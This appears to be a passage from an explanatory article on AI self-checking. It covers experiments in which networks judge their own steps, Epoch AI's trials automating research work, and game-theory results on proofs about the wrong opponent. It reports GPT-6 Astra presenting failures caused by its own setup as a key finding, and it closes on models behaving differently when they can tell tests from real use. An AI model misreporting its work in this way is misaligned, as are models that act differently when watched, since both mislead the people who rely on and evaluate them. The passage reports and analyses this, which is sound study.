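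The networks first learned to solve problems by imitating worked examples. A rule-based program then labelled steps from the networks' own attempts as right or wrong, and the networks learned to judge steps from these labels. One version gave a single verdict on the whole step, and another gave a separate verdict on each part. During a test, the network retried any step it rejected. It could also use "trace-back", returning to an earlier step after too many rejections.

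The table below shows the percentage of problems solved at the harder of the two training levels, which used multiplication of six- to eight-digit numbers and Sudokus with 36 to 53 blanks. The multiplication networks produced one verdict per step, and the Sudoku networks produced detailed verdicts.

| | No checking | Retries | Retries and trace-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 1 million parameters | 52.7% | 44.6% | 35.5% |
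| Multiplication, 4 million | 56.9% | 62.2% | 53.0% |
| Multiplication, 16 million | 65.2% | 76.7% | 74.9% |
| Sudoku, 4 million | 5.2% | 16.9% | 45.7% |
| Sudoku, 16 million | 46.9% | 57.9% | 70.7% |

Retries helped the 4- and 16-million-parameter networks on both tasks. Trace-back helped greatly with Sudoku but not at all with multiplication. Yu and colleagues attribute this difference to whether a network can detect an earlier mistake from its current position. A Sudoku board with two 5s in the same row is visibly wrong, so the network can detect the error and turn back. In multiplication, 27 × 30 + 109 looks as plausible as 27 × 30 + 108, and only redoing the earlier steps would reveal the mistake.

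The smallest multiplication network did worse when it checked its own steps. It approved 3.8% of wrong steps and rejected 37.6% of correct ones. These error rates sum to well below 1, so a designer who applied the theorem to them would have wrongly predicted that self-checking would help. Yu and colleagues attribute the worse performance to the high rate of false rejections. The theorem allows unlimited independent retries, but a real network has limited time and its retries are not independent.

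Learning to judge their own work also made many networks better at solving problems, even with checking switched off. The smallest network solved 2.0% of the harder multiplications after ordinary training and 52.7% when it had also learned to give verdicts. Nine of the twelve networks trained to check themselves improved in this way at one or more levels of difficulty and got worse at none. Yu and colleagues suggest that the extra task helps a network form better internal representations. If so, self-judgement is worth teaching even when nobody uses the verdicts.

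All of these gains were limited to problems similar to the training problems. No network solved more than 10% of the problems with nine- or ten-digit numbers. The largest network with single verdicts also judged its own work least reliably on these unfamiliar problems, where an agent would most need that judgment. It rejected 86.4% of correct steps on them, compared with 13.9% on the harder training level.

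### What reward does to the judge

Developers often train language models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. Yu and colleagues did the same with their networks, and the networks solved more of the harder training problems. Their judgement didn't improve in the same way. For the multiplication network with 4 million parameters and single verdicts, the results with retries were:

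| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 62.2% | 77.0% |
| Correct steps rejected | 23.6% | 1.8% |
| Wrong steps approved | 2.4% | 55.5% |

The network had become much more lenient. Most of its improvement came from proposing better steps, since its score with checking switched off rose from 56.9% to 73.6%. Checking added 5.3 percentage points before the extra training and only 3.4 afterwards. Across all the networks and tasks, false rejections fell by more than 5 percentage points in 25 cases, and false approvals rose in 20 of those.

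Yu and colleagues give two reasons for this. False rejections use up some of a limited number of attempts, so reducing them quickly improves results. Leniency is also easy to learn, because a network only has to adjust a few parameters near its output, whereas judging correctness more accurately takes real skill.

This trade was reasonable for multiplication but could be disastrous for an agent with a gate. Suppose the plan judge also became more lenient, though less so than this network, and approved every sound plan and 20% of the unsound ones. If 1 plan in 1,000 were sound, only about 0.5% of approved plans would be sound, down from 9%. These experiments gave the same reward for a wrong answer as for no answer. A designer who wants a cautious judge would have to penalize wrong answers more heavily or train the judge separately.

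In another experiment, the network could choose whether to check each step. Yu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with correct ones plus a controlled amount of error. They always approved 10% of wrong steps and varied the share of correct steps they rejected. When they rejected 10% of correct steps, the network learned to check about 60% of its steps. When they rejected 40%, it stopped checking.

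This shows that a network can learn whether its checks are worth doing. Some evidence suggests it can also learn where to use them. After training that encouraged varied attempts, the networks checked their work more often on harder multiplications. They may have been roughly estimating when they were likely to be wrong, but they could have produced the same pattern using only the length of the numbers.

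Yu and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to large language models, which can explain an error in words and correct it instead of just trying again. They studied this subject partly because other researchers had found that large models also detect only a limited share of their own reasoning errors.

### Models that review their own work

The research group Epoch AI tried to hand some of its own work to current models. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (summarized in Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff, and a score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could safely automate the task.

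In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. Epoch had dropped one basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

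One of the failures was in self-checking. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, although its own setup had caused them. To catch this error, the reviewer had to consider that the experimenter might have caused the failures. Checking the calculations wouldn't have revealed it, because 22% of the runs really did fail.

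In November, Epoch published results for newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees.

A mistake like GPT-6 Astra's may be hard for a model to catch by rereading its own work. In the example with 1 sound plan in 1,000, the second opinion helped only if its mistakes were independent of the first opinion's. A model may review its work with the same blind spots it had when writing it. If it left out a step because it didn't realize the step was necessary, it probably won't notice the omission when it rereads the plan.

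Self-review can still be useful. A model that misreads an experiment may notice that its code crashes, and it can often check a claim in arithmetic or a formal proof by a different method from the one that produced it. A reviewer should rely as much as possible on evidence other than the model's opinion, for example by running the code or measuring the level in the tank.

### Correct proofs about the wrong program

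Even an agent that makes no mistakes in its proofs can go wrong if it has only an estimate of what the proofs are about. Duclaux and colleagues give a precise example in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their TauDupocBot is a version of DupocBot that doesn't see the other program's code. It receives a belief, which is a list of programs that the opponent might be, with a probability for each. It then does the following:

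1. For each program on the list, it searches for a proof of at most k symbols that this program cooperates with TauDupocBot.
2. It adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it found a proof.
3. It cooperates if the total reaches a fixed threshold, and otherwise defects.

Suppose the threshold is 90%, and the belief assigns 92% to CooperateBot and 8% to DefectBot. TauDupocBot proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so its total is 92% and it cooperates. If the opponent is actually DefectBot, TauDupocBot gets 0 and DefectBot gets 3, even though every proof TauDupocBot found was correct, because those proofs were about CooperateBot.

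No program can exploit DupocBot in this way, because its proof is about the program it actually faces. TauDupocBot uses the same sound theory but lacks that protection. If its beliefs are accurate, so that a belief of 92% is right 92% of the time, its loss from exploitation is at least predictable. But an opponent that can influence the belief by looking like CooperateBot from outside can exploit TauDupocBot every time.

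Raising the threshold to 100% makes TauDupocBot cooperate only if it finds a proof for every program on the list. This still fails if the real opponent isn't on the list. Each proof also shows only what a program does when it is certain that it is facing TauDupocBot, and the real opponent may itself be unsure which program it is facing.

A language model that relies on its later judgement is in a similar position, with its later self as the opponent. It might correctly reason that a reviewer who catches 99% of errors will make a plan safe. If its later self catches only 60%, the argument is still valid, but it doesn't show that the model's plan is safe.

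Duclaux and colleagues also work out when partial information about an opponent is useless. They say that a player has "undetectable deviations" if it can replace any program it might submit with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player likes. An outcome is stable if neither player gains by switching programs. If both players have undetectable deviations, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, in which nobody sees any code, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

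In their example, one player sees only how the other's program behaves on a fixed set of test inputs, so the program can behave well on all of them and do anything on the rest. People who measure a language model's error rates, including how often it approves its own bad plans, are in this player's position. The tests can deter bad behaviour only if the program can't distinguish test inputs from the ones it will receive in real use.
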